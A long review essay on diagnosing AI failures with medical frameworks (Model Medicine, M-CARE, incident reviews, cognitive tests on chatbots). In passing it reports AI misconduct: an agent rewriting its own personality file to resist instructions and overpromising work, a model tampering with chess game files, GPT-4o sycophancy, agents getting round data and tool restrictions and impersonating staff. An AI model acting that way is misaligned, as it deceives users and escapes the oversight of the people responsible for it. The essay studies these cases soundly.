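Jeong wants to classify failures by cause, which requires a theory of where causes can lie. *Model Medicine* attributes behaviour to a Core and a Shell. The Core is the model's weights, and the Shell is everything around them, including the hardware, the system prompt, the conversation so far, stored memories and tools. Jeong compares the Core to DNA because the same weights can produce very different behaviour in different surroundings.

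A Shell can change a lot even while the weights stay fixed. Jeong describes an agent called Hazel_OC that had permission to edit a file defining its own personality. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times. The human operator made two of the edits and the agent made the other 12, which included deleting the phrase "eager to please" and giving itself the right to push back against instructions. An engineer who examined only the weights would have missed all of these changes.

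The Core and Shell are part of a much larger plan that has 15 subdisciplines in four divisions. The basic sciences include model anatomy and genetics, the clinical sciences include diagnosis and treatment, and the other two divisions cover populations of models and the design of new ones. Much of the plan gives medical names to existing research. For example, work on the insides of networks is called anatomy and physiology, and further training is called a treatment. Jeong says the plan is meant to expose gaps, and it exposes at least one, since researchers have many tools for examining weights but, by Jeong's account, no systematic tool for examining a model's instructions and surroundings.

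Most of the evidence that Core and Shell interact comes from Agora-12, a simulated economy in which agents trade, negotiate and try to survive on limited resources. Jeong ran 720 agents built on four models. Among agents running Mistral 7B, 95% of those given a citizen persona survived, compared with only 15% of those given a merchant persona. Claude Haiku's results hardly changed with the persona. An agent's starting position accounted for up to half of the variation in behaviour, more than any other single factor. A separate analysis found that the effect of the language used depended on the model, though this result only just passes the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.039).

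A later experiment, in Jeong's *M-CARE*, isolates the Shell better. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses each round whether to cooperate or betray. They played ten matches without special instructions, and ten in which one copy was told to win first and be aggressive and the other to defend carefully and never lose. Neither instruction mentioned betrayal, but cooperation fell from about 95% to about 20%. The weights were the same throughout, so the instructions must have caused the drop.

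Jeong repeated the exercise in four other games and scored the Shell's influence from 0 to 1. The score was 0.75 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.65 in poker, 0.58 in the hidden-role game Avalon, 0.35 in the word game Codenames and 0.10 in chess. Jeong concludes that instructions matter less when a model has many possible moves and knows the game well.

The lower end of this scale is weakly supported. Before rescaling, the measured change was 0.22 in Avalon, 0.22 in Codenames and 0.24 in chess, so the order of those three games comes from the rescaling. Jeong warns readers to treat the scores only as a ranking, and reports that the ranking holds under several measurement methods. The better evidence about chess is that the model ignored an instruction to avoid a particular opening.

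### One symptom, two repairs

Jeong's two hallucinating models show the difference between the two kinds of classification. Suppose they are the chatbots of two museums that both opened in 1912, and each tells a visitor that its museum opened in 1921. The first model learned the wrong date from a misprint that many websites had copied. The second model's training text hardly mentioned its museum, but its system prompt requires it to always give a specific answer. It produced 1921 because that is a plausible year for a museum to open.

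A visitor sees the same symptom in both cases, but an engineer could tell them apart with a few tests. If the engineer asked the question twenty times, the first model would probably give 1921 nearly every time, while the second would give various years. If the engineer deleted the instruction to be specific, the second model might start to answer "I don't know", but the first would still give 1921.

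The repairs differ too. New instructions could fix the second model, but the first needs further training or a direct edit to its weights. Teaching the second model the correct date would fix that answer, but the model would still invent the architect's name. The museums could correct the date in both models' answers by putting it in the system prompt, which would be sensible but would not help anyone find the cause.

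Jeong would call the first case a retrieval failure in the Core and the second inflated confidence caused by the Shell. *Psychopathia Machinalis* would most naturally classify both as Synthetic Confabulation. DSA-1 divides hallucination into several disorders, so it might separate the two cases, but only if the person making the diagnosis already had some idea of the cause.

Medicine once had a similar problem with fevers. In the seventeenth century the English physician Thomas Sydenham grouped them by whether they were continuous or came and went. This helped doctors recognise a fever but not treat it, because malaria, typhoid and an infection of the heart can all produce fevers that come and go. In the nineteenth century the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow began to classify diseases by what had gone wrong in the tissues. Jeong wants to classify AI failures in the same way, by what has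 gone wrong inside the system.

Virchow could examine the tissue, but a customer of an AI company usually can't alter the weights and often can't read the system prompt, so they would mostly be guessing if they sorted failures by mechanism. Anyone with a transcript can classify failures by symptom, and the resulting groups give researchers something to investigate. But averages over such a group can mislead. If half of the models that "hallucinate" are like the first museum's and half are like the second's, a new instruction might halve the errors overall by fixing one half of the models and not helping the other. Caramazza made the same complaint about averaging patients who share only a diagnosis.

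A catalogue can record both symptoms and causes. Shah and colleagues recorded the symptom and the root cause of each agent fault separately, so a reader can group the faults by either one and leave the cause blank if nobody knows it. *Psychopathia Machinalis* partly mixes the two. It groups failures by behaviour but requires each dysfunction to have a distinct cause. It also separates two kinds of disturbing persona by whether the model learned to imitate the persona from its data or developed it by itself, which an observer could not always tell from a transcript alone.

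### Jeong's five categories

Jeong sorted 20 cases into five categories by the supposed location of the cause. The first is named after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which people mark the answers they prefer. The entries in the last column of the table describe similar behaviour, but their authors did not match them to Jeong's categories.

| Jeong's category | Supposed source of the problem | Example | Similar entries in the manuals |
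|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF Performance Artifacts | Training that rewards seeming helpful or competent | Agreeing with incorrect medical diagnoses | Parasitic Hyperempathy (*Psychopathia Machinalis*); excessive agreement with prompts (DSA-1) |
| Shell-Core Override Pathology | Instructions that conflict with the model's defaults | Cooperation collapsing under competitive instructions | Personality Inversion, when a prompt causes it (*Psychopathia Machinalis*) |
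| Context and Memory Conditions | The accumulated conversation and stored memories | Staying confident after losing track of the context | Hallucination from memory errors (DSA-1) |
| Core Identity and Plasticity | Dispositions in the weights | Behaving like a different model in Korean than in English | Fractured Self-Simulation (*Psychopathia Machinalis*) |
| Stress, Methodology, and Boundary Conditions | No single source | Altering the game's files when told to win at chess | Terminal Value Rebinding (*Psychopathia Machinalis*); goal misalignment (DSA-1) |

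A case can belong to more than one category. An agent that follows its instructions too rigidly fits the first category because training rewarded obedience, and the second because the instructions suppress the model's own judgement. Jeong compares this to a patient having both depression and anxiety, and describes the classification as a working hypothesis.

The fifth category holds whatever did not fit elsewhere, so it is not really a mechanism. It includes two lessons about measurement, one of which came from a model that looked healthy or sick depending on whether Jeong analysed its actions or the content of what it wrote. The fourth category covers differences between models that Jeong does not consider disorders in themselves. The first museum's chatbot has no obvious place in any of the five. Errors in training data are one of Jeong's examples of a fault in the Core, but no category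 covers models that learned something false.

The first category, the largest with seven cases, has a more serious problem, which is that it is named after a cause Jeong has not tested. Five of the cases come from Hazel_OC, the agent that edited its own personality file, and rest on the agent's reports about itself. In one, it promised to do 94% of the tasks it was given and carried out 31%. Jeong attributes this to training that rewarded agreeing to a task but not finishing it. That is plausible, but a proper test would compare the same model before and after this training.

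Jeong's own data give reason for caution about such explanations. The tendency to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma had seemed to come from training on human preferences. But when Jeong tested three small models, Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 cooperated in every round, while Llama 3.1 and its opponent both cooperated in only 53% of rounds. Jeong now says the source of the tendency is unclear and plans to compare models before and after training. The five categories are therefore best read as guesses about mechanism, though controlled experiments support one case in the second category.

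### Do different people reach the same diagnosis?

A classification is of little use if two people put the same failure in different categories. According to *Medicine for artificial intelligence*, psychiatric diagnosis became much more consistent after the third edition of the DSM set out clearer criteria in 1980. Of the AI schemes, only *Psychopathia Machinalis* reports a measurement of agreement.

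Watson and Hessami recruited 12 colleagues, three of whom called themselves experts, and gave them short descriptions of 20 real incidents. The participants chose one of three possible diagnoses for each incident. On average, 83.8% of them chose the most common diagnosis.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each participant's own choice helps decide which answer is most common. If 12 people guessed at random among three options, about 48% of their choices would still match the most common one. The participants clearly did better than that.

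A better measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between two people with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Psychopathia Machinalis* reports a kappa of 0.70 for two of its three experts. If chance agreement was about one third, the two agreed on 16 of the 20 incidents, since (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) is about 0.70. By convention, a kappa of 0.70 counts as substantial agreement. With only 20 incidents, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.95, and the figure doesn't cover the two pairs that include the third expert.

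The test was also easy. Participants chose from three diagnoses, whereas a user of the manual must choose from 32. Some of the descriptions also nearly contain the answer. In one, researchers concluded that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the options is a disorder defined as lying about its own reasoning process. In another, a jailbroken chatbot has a "malicious twin persona", and one of the options is a disorder defined as a malicious "evil twin" persona. Participants may therefore have been matching phrases. A harder test would give them the raw transcripts and the whole manual.

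The researchers behind DSA-1 propose measuring kappa on shared cases but have not reported doing so. Jeong also wrote detailed criteria for five syndromes, separate from the five categories, so that two people examining the same data would reach the same diagnosis. When *Model Medicine* appeared, Jeong had applied those criteria to one case. A single research group documented all 20 later cases.

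Agreement alone would not be enough, because everyone might classify both museum chatbots' failures as hallucination even though the underlying faults are different.

### Does the diagnosis predict the repair?

A diagnosis would be most useful to an engineer if it predicted which repair will work. Jeong points out that AI researchers have an advantage over doctors here, because they can copy the model they are diagnosing. They could record a diagnosis for each of a hundred failures, then try new instructions on one copy of the model, further training on a second, and nothing on a third. If classifying failures by mechanism is worthwhile, it should predict the successful repair more accurately than symptoms alone.

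Neither the two manuals nor Jeong report a trial like this. *Psychopathia Machinalis* lists tests of its suggested remedies as future work. Jeong has used a set of scans called Neural MRI to compare models before and after further training, but that work did not test the five categories.

*M-CARE* describes one small repair. Over 30 days, the agent Hazel_OC received 312 instructions, 76 of them fairly ambiguous, and asked no clarifying questions. It carried out 54% of the ambiguous instructions correctly. After someone added a rule about asking for clarification, no work had to be redone for ten days, and Jeong concludes that the condition is easy to treat.

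Jeong's figures imply about 35 misunderstandings in the first 30 days, about seven of which led to rework. At that rate, ten days would include two or three cases of rework on average, and if they occurred at random, about 9% of ten-day periods would have none. The result is encouraging but could easily be luck, and there was no untreated copy of the agent for comparison.

Even if the repair worked, it is awkward for the classification. Jeong puts this disorder in the first category, as a product of training, and says elsewhere that treating a fault in the Core with new instructions is "palliative at best". Yet new instructions apparently removed the problem. The fault could still be in the Core, just as glasses can correct a person's vision without changing the eye. But the category did not identify the repair that worked, and a successful repair doesn't show where the fault was.

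The withdrawn GPT-4o update is better evidence about where a failure originates. OpenAI had changed the model's training, and Jeong judges that the standard ChatGPT instructions did not cause the flattery. This suggests that something in the update did, though it is unclear which part of the new training was responsible.

### Does the same disorder appear in other models?

A disorder seen in only one system may be a quirk of that system. To count as a disorder of AI in general, it should appear in models that different companies trained on different data. Sycophancy fits this criterion well. Jeong's cases include sycophancy in GPT-4o and a study in which several language models agreed with wrong medical diagnoses. Other researchers documented both independently.

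*Psychopathia Machinalis* also matches its dysfunctions to reported incidents at several major AI companies. But Watson and Hessami had used the same collection of incidents to develop the categories, so a good fit was likely. A fair test would need incidents they had not seen.

A second requirement is some idea of what is normal. Neuropsychologists compare a patient with healthy controls, but Jeong admits that Agora-12 only compared models with each other. This led Jeong to misdiagnose Mistral 7B, whose survival depended heavily on its persona, with Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome. Jeong later decided that the simulation was more like a treadmill test, in which a healthy heart may show an irregular rhythm under strain, and reclassified the behaviour as a trait. Yet *Model Medicine* still uses models that Jeong considers healthy as the leading examples of two of the five syndromes. Mistral illustrates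 Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome, and Claude Haiku, whose rigidity Jeong considers harmless, illustrates a syndrome of models too rigid to adapt.

The evidence of recurrence is weakest for Hazel_OC, the agent that supplied eight of the 20 cases in *M-CARE*. Four of its supposed disorders are never asking for clarification, finishing tasks that it should have abandoned, promising work that it doesn't do, and sounding equally confident whether or not it has grounds. Jeong acknowledges that these may all be part of one condition, because they appeared together in a single agent. Neuropsychologists would call this only an association. Evidence that the disorders are separate would require other agents, such as one that asks no questions but keeps its promises and another that asks questions but breaks its promises.

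## How should a single failure be recorded and investigated?

If an entry in a catalogue of AI failures leaves out the facts that would separate one explanation from another, reclassifying the entry later won't recover them. Those facts disappear quickly because companies keep replacing their models.

### What a record has to contain

When the shop chatbot told a customer she had sixty days to return her shoes, a note that "the chatbot got the returns policy wrong" would have been accurate but of little use to an engineer. The engineer would need the complete instructions, the settings, the full log, and the exact version of the model, since the vendor may have changed it a week later. The settings matter because one of them, temperature, controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, and when it is high the same question can get different answers. The log should contain everything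 the model received and produced, including any documents it looked up. If it shows an entry from the shop's own database reading "60 days", the engineer has found the fault.

People often report a failure without saying how many attempts it took. Someone who asks a question 200 times and posts the one absurd answer may have found a failure that happens about 0.5% of the time, but the screenshot looks the same as one from a model that fails every time. Conversely, if a failure happens in 5% of attempts, an engineer who repeats the question ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95 to the power of 10), and may conclude that the user made it up. Even a hundred attempts without a failure only rule out rates above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

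Investigators should also check whether the failure recurs in a new conversation, when the question is reworded, and after an update. A failure that recurs in all three cases probably reflects something stable in the system. Near misses need the same record as incidents. If a shop assistant corrects the chatbot before the customer relies on its answer, nobody loses money, but the fault remains and could still affect the next customer.

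### A case report in thirteen sections

M-CARE, Jeong's format for reports on single failures, is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It adapts the CARE guidelines, which medical researchers published in 2013 so that doctors would write up unusual patients consistently. The form has 13 sections, all listed in the table below.

The longest section gives the examination findings in four layers: what the model does by default, what it did this time, how its instructions influenced it, and what chain of causes connects these. A reporter who knows nothing about one layer has to leave it visibly empty, which is an advantage over a blog post. Another section lists rival explanations, and there is also a place for the model's own account of its behaviour. Jeong admits that this account may be invented after the fact, but would rather record it than lose it.

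One section assesses the case on four axes, an idea from the third edition of the DSM. The first axis covers the tendencies in the weights, and the second covers the instructions. The third covers how the two relate, since instructions can reinforce a tendency, oppose it or have nothing to do with it. The fourth covers the rest of the situation, such as the conversation so far, the hardware and the type of task. Jeong finds the third axis the most informative because instructions and tendencies conflict in most of the pathological cases.

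Each report also carries a grade for the strength of its evidence.

| Level | Kind of evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's own account, an anecdote or uncontrolled observation | 8 |
| 2 | Structured observation with partial controls | 11 |
| 3 | A controlled experiment that changes one thing, repeated by the same group | 1 |
| 4 | The same experiment, repeated by an independent group | 0 |

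All eight cases at the first level come from Hazel_OC's reports about itself. Of the 11 cases at the second level, seven come from simulations and four from published sources. The prisoner's dilemma experiment is the only case at the third level.

The second level is broad. One of its cases, the Muzzle Effect, concerns how often Mistral 7B talked about governance in a simulated society. Governance was the subject of 16.8% of its utterances with no persona and 15.7% with a merchant persona. Jeong concludes that a persona suppresses some behaviour as well as adding some, and calls the theoretical significance large. But the case summary gives percentages without counts. If there were 5,000 independent utterances in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in seven. M-CARE has no separate field for the number of attempts, although a careful reporter could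 include it when describing how the data were collected.

Independent replication would be especially useful because most of the group's experiments used Claude models, and two instances of Claude helped design the experiments and analyse the results.

### The GPT-4o update on the form

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is number 16 in Jeong's collection. OpenAI published two accounts of it within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much weight on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave a much fuller account, and Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage. The table fills in the 13 sections, mostly from those two posts.

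| Section | The GPT-4o update | Can outsiders fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identification | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, as updated on 24–25 April 2025. OpenAI gave no version number and did not quote the system prompt | Partly |
| 2. Presenting concern | Flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions | Yes |
| 3. Summary of events | Release complete on Friday, problem clear by Sunday, new instructions that night, return to the earlier version from Monday | Partly, since the internal steps come from OpenAI |
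| 4. Observation context | Ordinary use, plus OpenAI's internal data. Jeong assigns level 2 | Partly |
| 5. Model history | Five major updates in about a year. OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy | Partly |
| 6. Examination findings | Many conversations, but no published findings about the weights | Behaviour only |
| 7. Diagnosis | Sycophancy produced by training on human feedback | As a hypothesis |
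| 8. Rival explanations | Stored memories, the system prompt, or several training changes acting together | They can list them but not test them |
| 9. Four axes | Fault in the weights, standard instructions, conflict between the two, a service with 500 million weekly users | Partly |
| 10. Treatment | New instructions, then the earlier version | Only what OpenAI announced |
| 11. Model's own account | None in OpenAI's posts | Not since the withdrawal |
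| 12. Prognosis | Relief with the earlier version, possible return after later training | As a guess |
| 13. Follow-up | OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches | Only by testing later versions |

The most important gap is in the examination findings, because outsiders cannot establish what in the training went wrong. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial individually, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI suspected that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Jeong instead attributes the failure to successive rounds of training that amplified the flattery.

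OpenAI could have settled this by experiment. The three changes can be combined in eight ways, including using none of them, so it could have trained eight versions and measured how much each flattered people. OpenAI described no such experiment in its posts and called its explanation an early assessment. Level 2 therefore looks too high, since unverified reports and uncontrolled observation belong at level 1 by Jeong's definitions, and outsiders had little other evidence.

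The flattery stopped when OpenAI removed the update, which is evidence that the update caused it. But OpenAI had also given the model new instructions on Sunday night. Until the earlier version was fully restored, which took about a day, people were using the faulty weights with those new instructions. A researcher who pooled Saturday's conversations with Monday's would be mixing two conditions, and could not separate them without the time of each conversation.

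OpenAI's account of why its checks failed may be the most useful part. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the new model, and OpenAI looked at measures including their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new training reward used the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial because of the fault the trial should have caught. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. M-CARE has no obvious section for the decision to launch, though it was probably the easiest cause to fix.

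### Hospital reviews and forensic investigations

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* describes a hospital review, called AI M&M, that starts when a clinician or a monitoring system spots an error or near miss involving AI. Staff record what happened and preserve the evidence, a panel from several professions examines it, and somebody becomes responsible for a correction by a set date. The review does not assign blame, so that people will speak openly.

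The form has two parts because a busy doctor can't be expected to investigate the technical details. The doctor fills in 12 fields, including the exact input, the output, what a safe output would have been and what harm could have followed. An investigator then fills in 10 more, including the verified version, the system prompt and whether anyone had approved the tool for this use. If the hospital can't identify the version or has no logs, the reviewers record that as a separate weakness. This is sensible because poor documentation would otherwise make a system's report look better.

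The panel classifies each case by trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. One of the five worked examples involves methotrexate, a rheumatoid arthritis drug that patients normally take weekly and that can kill them if they take it daily. A new patient's records listed the dose but not the frequency, and her pill bottle was labeled for daily use. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended refilling the prescription as a daily dose. The trigger was the incomplete record and the mislabeled bottle, and the mechanism was that the model deferred to a wrong source. The corrective actions included an automatic check of the dosing frequency and a pharmacist's review.

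"Deference to a wrong source" is only a symptom, but the hospital doesn't need to know the mechanism behind it, because it can't retrain Claude, and a fixed rule that blocks daily methotrexate works whatever caused the mistake.

The example also shows why a record should include the model's instructions. The system prompt told the model to name any missing information and explain how it would change the recommendation. The model did the opposite, so a lack of instruction can't explain the error. But neither part of the form has a field for the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether Claude makes this mistake every time or made it once.

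Two reviewers classified the five cases on all four dimensions and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, so their agreement is weak evidence that independent reviewers would agree. The paper states that the scheme still needs testing across reviewers and institutions.

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, Baggili and Behzadan (2019) start from the needs of courts and insurers. They want an investigation to establish the sequence of events, whether anyone acted maliciously, who is responsible and whether the failure was preventable. US courts weigh whether an expert's method has been tested, its known error rate, whether it has passed peer review and whether the relevant scientists accept it. Few methods for explaining a neural network's behaviour could have met that standard in 2019, and Baggili and Behzadan list the difficulty of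 explaining AI decisions among the main obstacles to AI forensics.

They sort evidence by where an investigator would find it. Training evidence includes the data, the reward and the history of changes to both, which might reveal tampering. Substrate evidence comes from the hardware and software that host the system, and covers faults such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Application evidence consists mostly of usage logs. Model evidence includes the model's activations, but the investigator first needs proof that it is the right model. That proof can come from a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A hash would have been useful for GPT-4o, whose updates outsiders could identify only by date.

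The three approaches look for causes in different places.

| Where the cause may lie | M-CARE | AI M&M | AI forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | First axis (weights) | Mechanism field, with repairs mostly by the vendor | Training and model evidence |
| Surrounding software | Second and fourth axes | Version, settings, source data and interface | Application and substrate evidence |
| User | No axis of its own | User's role, and how the user read the output | Usage logs, signs of malice |
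| Team | No axis of its own | Workflow and handovers | No category of its own |
| Organisation | No axis of its own | Approval, monitoring and oversight | Questions of liability and prevention |

Blameless reviews and forensic investigations are hard to combine. A nurse who knows that her account may end up in court has a good reason to leave things out. But a review that cannot assign blame is poorly suited to cases where someone deliberately poisoned the training data.

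### When the fault lies between agents

None of these forms would easily identify a fault in how several AI agents divide up their work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents can behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

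In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

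In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent split it into eight pieces and gave each to a different coder agent. Each arrangement ran about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was about 59 points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The drop was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Each model had the same weights in both arrangements, so the organisation of the work must have made the difference.

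The proposed mechanism is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave an emergency to someone else. A coder assigned one module often never ran the finished program, so it never saw that the program would send sick patients home. Coders who did see this were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone. Someone writing a case report on one such coder might find nothing wrong, because it had done the task it was given.

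Srinivasan and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, another Claude model read the logs and recorded separately whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, which was not statistically significant, so the behaviours accounted for about 84% of the original gap.

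That figure deserves some caution. The model that read the logs was given each run's final result beforehand, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation. Trying to fix the program is also so similar to improving its score that the adjustment was bound to shrink the gap.

The second test is more convincing because the researchers changed the arrangement themselves. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the score by 26 points on average. Reminding the agents about safety can't explain the gain, because telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not reliably close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close it either. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written safety specification and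 raised the score by 32 points.

The explanation was weaker on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Teams again did worse, but diffusion of responsibility consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one. All the models came from one company, so nobody yet knows whether the same remedy works for other companies' models.

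### Companies that investigate their own agents

Srinivasan and colleagues could save every log because they designed the experiment. Companies have had to look for failures in records they kept for other reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a restriction on data, and getting round the limits of a web tool. According to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), the actions included sending that tip and filing visa forms.

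Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders can't fill in several sections of a form like M-CARE.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected the models to the real internet. At least part of the fault was therefore in the tests, and a report that recorded only what Claude did would have missed it.

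Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch of transcripts containing the fourth incident. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

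The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also alike, since they came from one partner's tests, and a search that finds them might miss a different kind of failure. Claude was also reviewing transcripts from its own family of models, which is another reason for a second opinion. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

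In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, describes three events from October 2026. They happened during an outside alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. A website's owner can usually see when requests arrived and what they were for, but whoever ran the agents has the records of the model's version, instructions and written reasoning. A full case report therefore needs both sets of records.

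A report without the second set contains little. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects reports of AI agents behaving unexpectedly on the public internet. One entry from October 2026 describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers in five archives, with the note "Model and operator unknown". An observer could fill in the presenting concern in M-CARE, but would have to leave even the model's identity blank.

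### What one case is worth

A single case can refute a theory, as KF's did, or be the first sign of something new. Jeong points out that doctors first recognised AIDS through reports of unusual infections in previously healthy young men. But in both examples, other people could examine the patients or find more like them.

The neurologist Oliver Sacks wrote the best-known case histories, in books such as *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. In December 2025, Rachel Aviv reported in The New Yorker that Sacks had admitted in his private journals to inventing some details, such as powers of speech that his patients did not have. Doctors often change details to protect a patient's privacy, so readers could not tell a disguise from an invention. The findings about HM and KF rest on published test scores rather than on Sacks's accounts, and many researchers tested HM over several decades.

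AI case histories carry a similar risk, which is greatest in the Hazel_OC cases because the agent is reporting its own failures. Jeong acknowledges that it is unclear how accurately the agent describes itself and how much a human helped design its observations. A full log would settle some of this, because anyone could count the 76 ambiguous instructions, judge whether they were ambiguous, and check that the agent never asked a question. If someone had published a hash of the log at the time, readers could also confirm that nobody had edited it since.

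Replication corrects other mistakes. An honest reporter with a perfect log may have seen a fluke, or may have blamed the instructions for behavior the weights would have produced anyway. Another group can find this out by running the same model with and without the instructions, if the model is still available. Jeong has released the 20 reports and the experimental data, so other groups can check the prisoner's dilemma result this way. They can't do the same for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o unless OpenAI makes it available.

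Researchers tend to publish the most striking cases, as neuropsychologists did, and neither logs nor replication can correct for this. To learn how common a failure is, a researcher also has to count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Even Anthropic's four incidents in 481 million transcripts do not give a meaningful rate, because in many of those transcripts the model could not have reached an outside system.

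## Do clinical tests of brain damage work on AI models?

Neurologists can check for brain damage by giving a patient a short standard test and comparing the score with those of healthy people. Several groups have given such tests to AI models. Researchers have learned little from tests taken straight from the clinic, but they have found specific weaknesses with some tests designed or rebuilt for models.

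### A dementia test for chatbots

The best-known attempt appeared in December 2024 in the Christmas issue of The BMJ, which traditionally carries light-hearted research. Two neurologists and a data scientist gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a set of short tasks that doctors use to screen older people for dementia. A score of 26 or more out of 30 generally counts as normal. According to BMJ Group's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, ChatGPT-4o scored 26, ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored 25, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. All five did badly at drawing a clock face and at joining circled numbers and letters in order. The two Gemini models also failed to recall five words after a delay.

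The researchers compared the lower scores of older versions to those of older patients, and Live Science put the idea in its headline, *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*. But decline means that the same mind got worse over time. ChatGPT-4 was an earlier design than ChatGPT-4o, and its weights did not degrade while OpenAI was building the newer model.

These scores are now out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on easy questions, more than half of which included a picture. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

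Even a perfect 30 on the MoCA would not show that a model was healthy, because the pass mark is meant for people and does not suit all of them. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* reports that only 52.5% of a group of cognitively intact people from ethnic minorities in the UK reached the MoCA's pass mark, though 96.5% and 98.0% of them passed two other screening tests. People with less schooling or weaker English passed less often. A cutoff that nearly half of a healthy group misses is unlikely to separate healthy models from impaired ones.

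Several items also measure something different in an AI model. A patient looks at the page and draws a clock by hand, but a language model has to write code or arrange characters, so a misshapen clock may only show that this is an awkward way to draw. Delayed recall is easier for a chatbot than for a patient. The patient has to remember the five words through several other tasks, but the chatbot still has them in the conversation, so getting all five right mainly shows that it can copy.

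The total score hides these differences, as benchmark averages do. ChatGPT-4o reached the pass mark despite doing badly on two tasks that most healthy adults find easy.

### An aphasia test without speech

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025) made a more careful attempt in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*. They worked with speech-language pathologists to adapt a clinical test for systems that only read and write. They removed everything that depends on hearing, pictures, gestures or the movements of speech, which left four subtests of five items each.

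| Subtest | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connected text | Write three to five sentences | "Tell me about your first job" |
| Word comprehension | Choose one of six words | Which item do people wear on their feet? |
| Sentence comprehension | Answer yes or no | "Do you cut the grass with an axe?" |
| Repetition | Copy a word or sentence exactly | "catastrophe" |

A language model has never had a job, and many models would point this out on the first subtest, so the researchers use system prompts that discourage such remarks. A model then does well by fluently inventing a first job, even though *Psychopathia Machinalis* lists an invented life history as a disorder.

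Each subtest also has only five items. A model that gets 90% of such questions right has a 59% chance of a perfect score (0.9 to the power of 5), so the battery will often miss a mild deficit. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores three out of five on sentence comprehension. Roll and colleagues plan to use harder items and a better balance of yes and no answers.

A simple program can mark three of the subtests. Marking the connected text takes more judgement, because the marker has to look for 19 signs of aphasia, such as invented words, missing function words and inappropriate repetition. Roll and colleagues gave this job to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a definition and an example of each sign. They checked its marking on 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from language models they had deliberately damaged. Five speech-language pathologists also marked the texts, but only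 82 texts had more than one human marker. On those 82, Cohen's kappa was 0.286 between the human experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority verdict.

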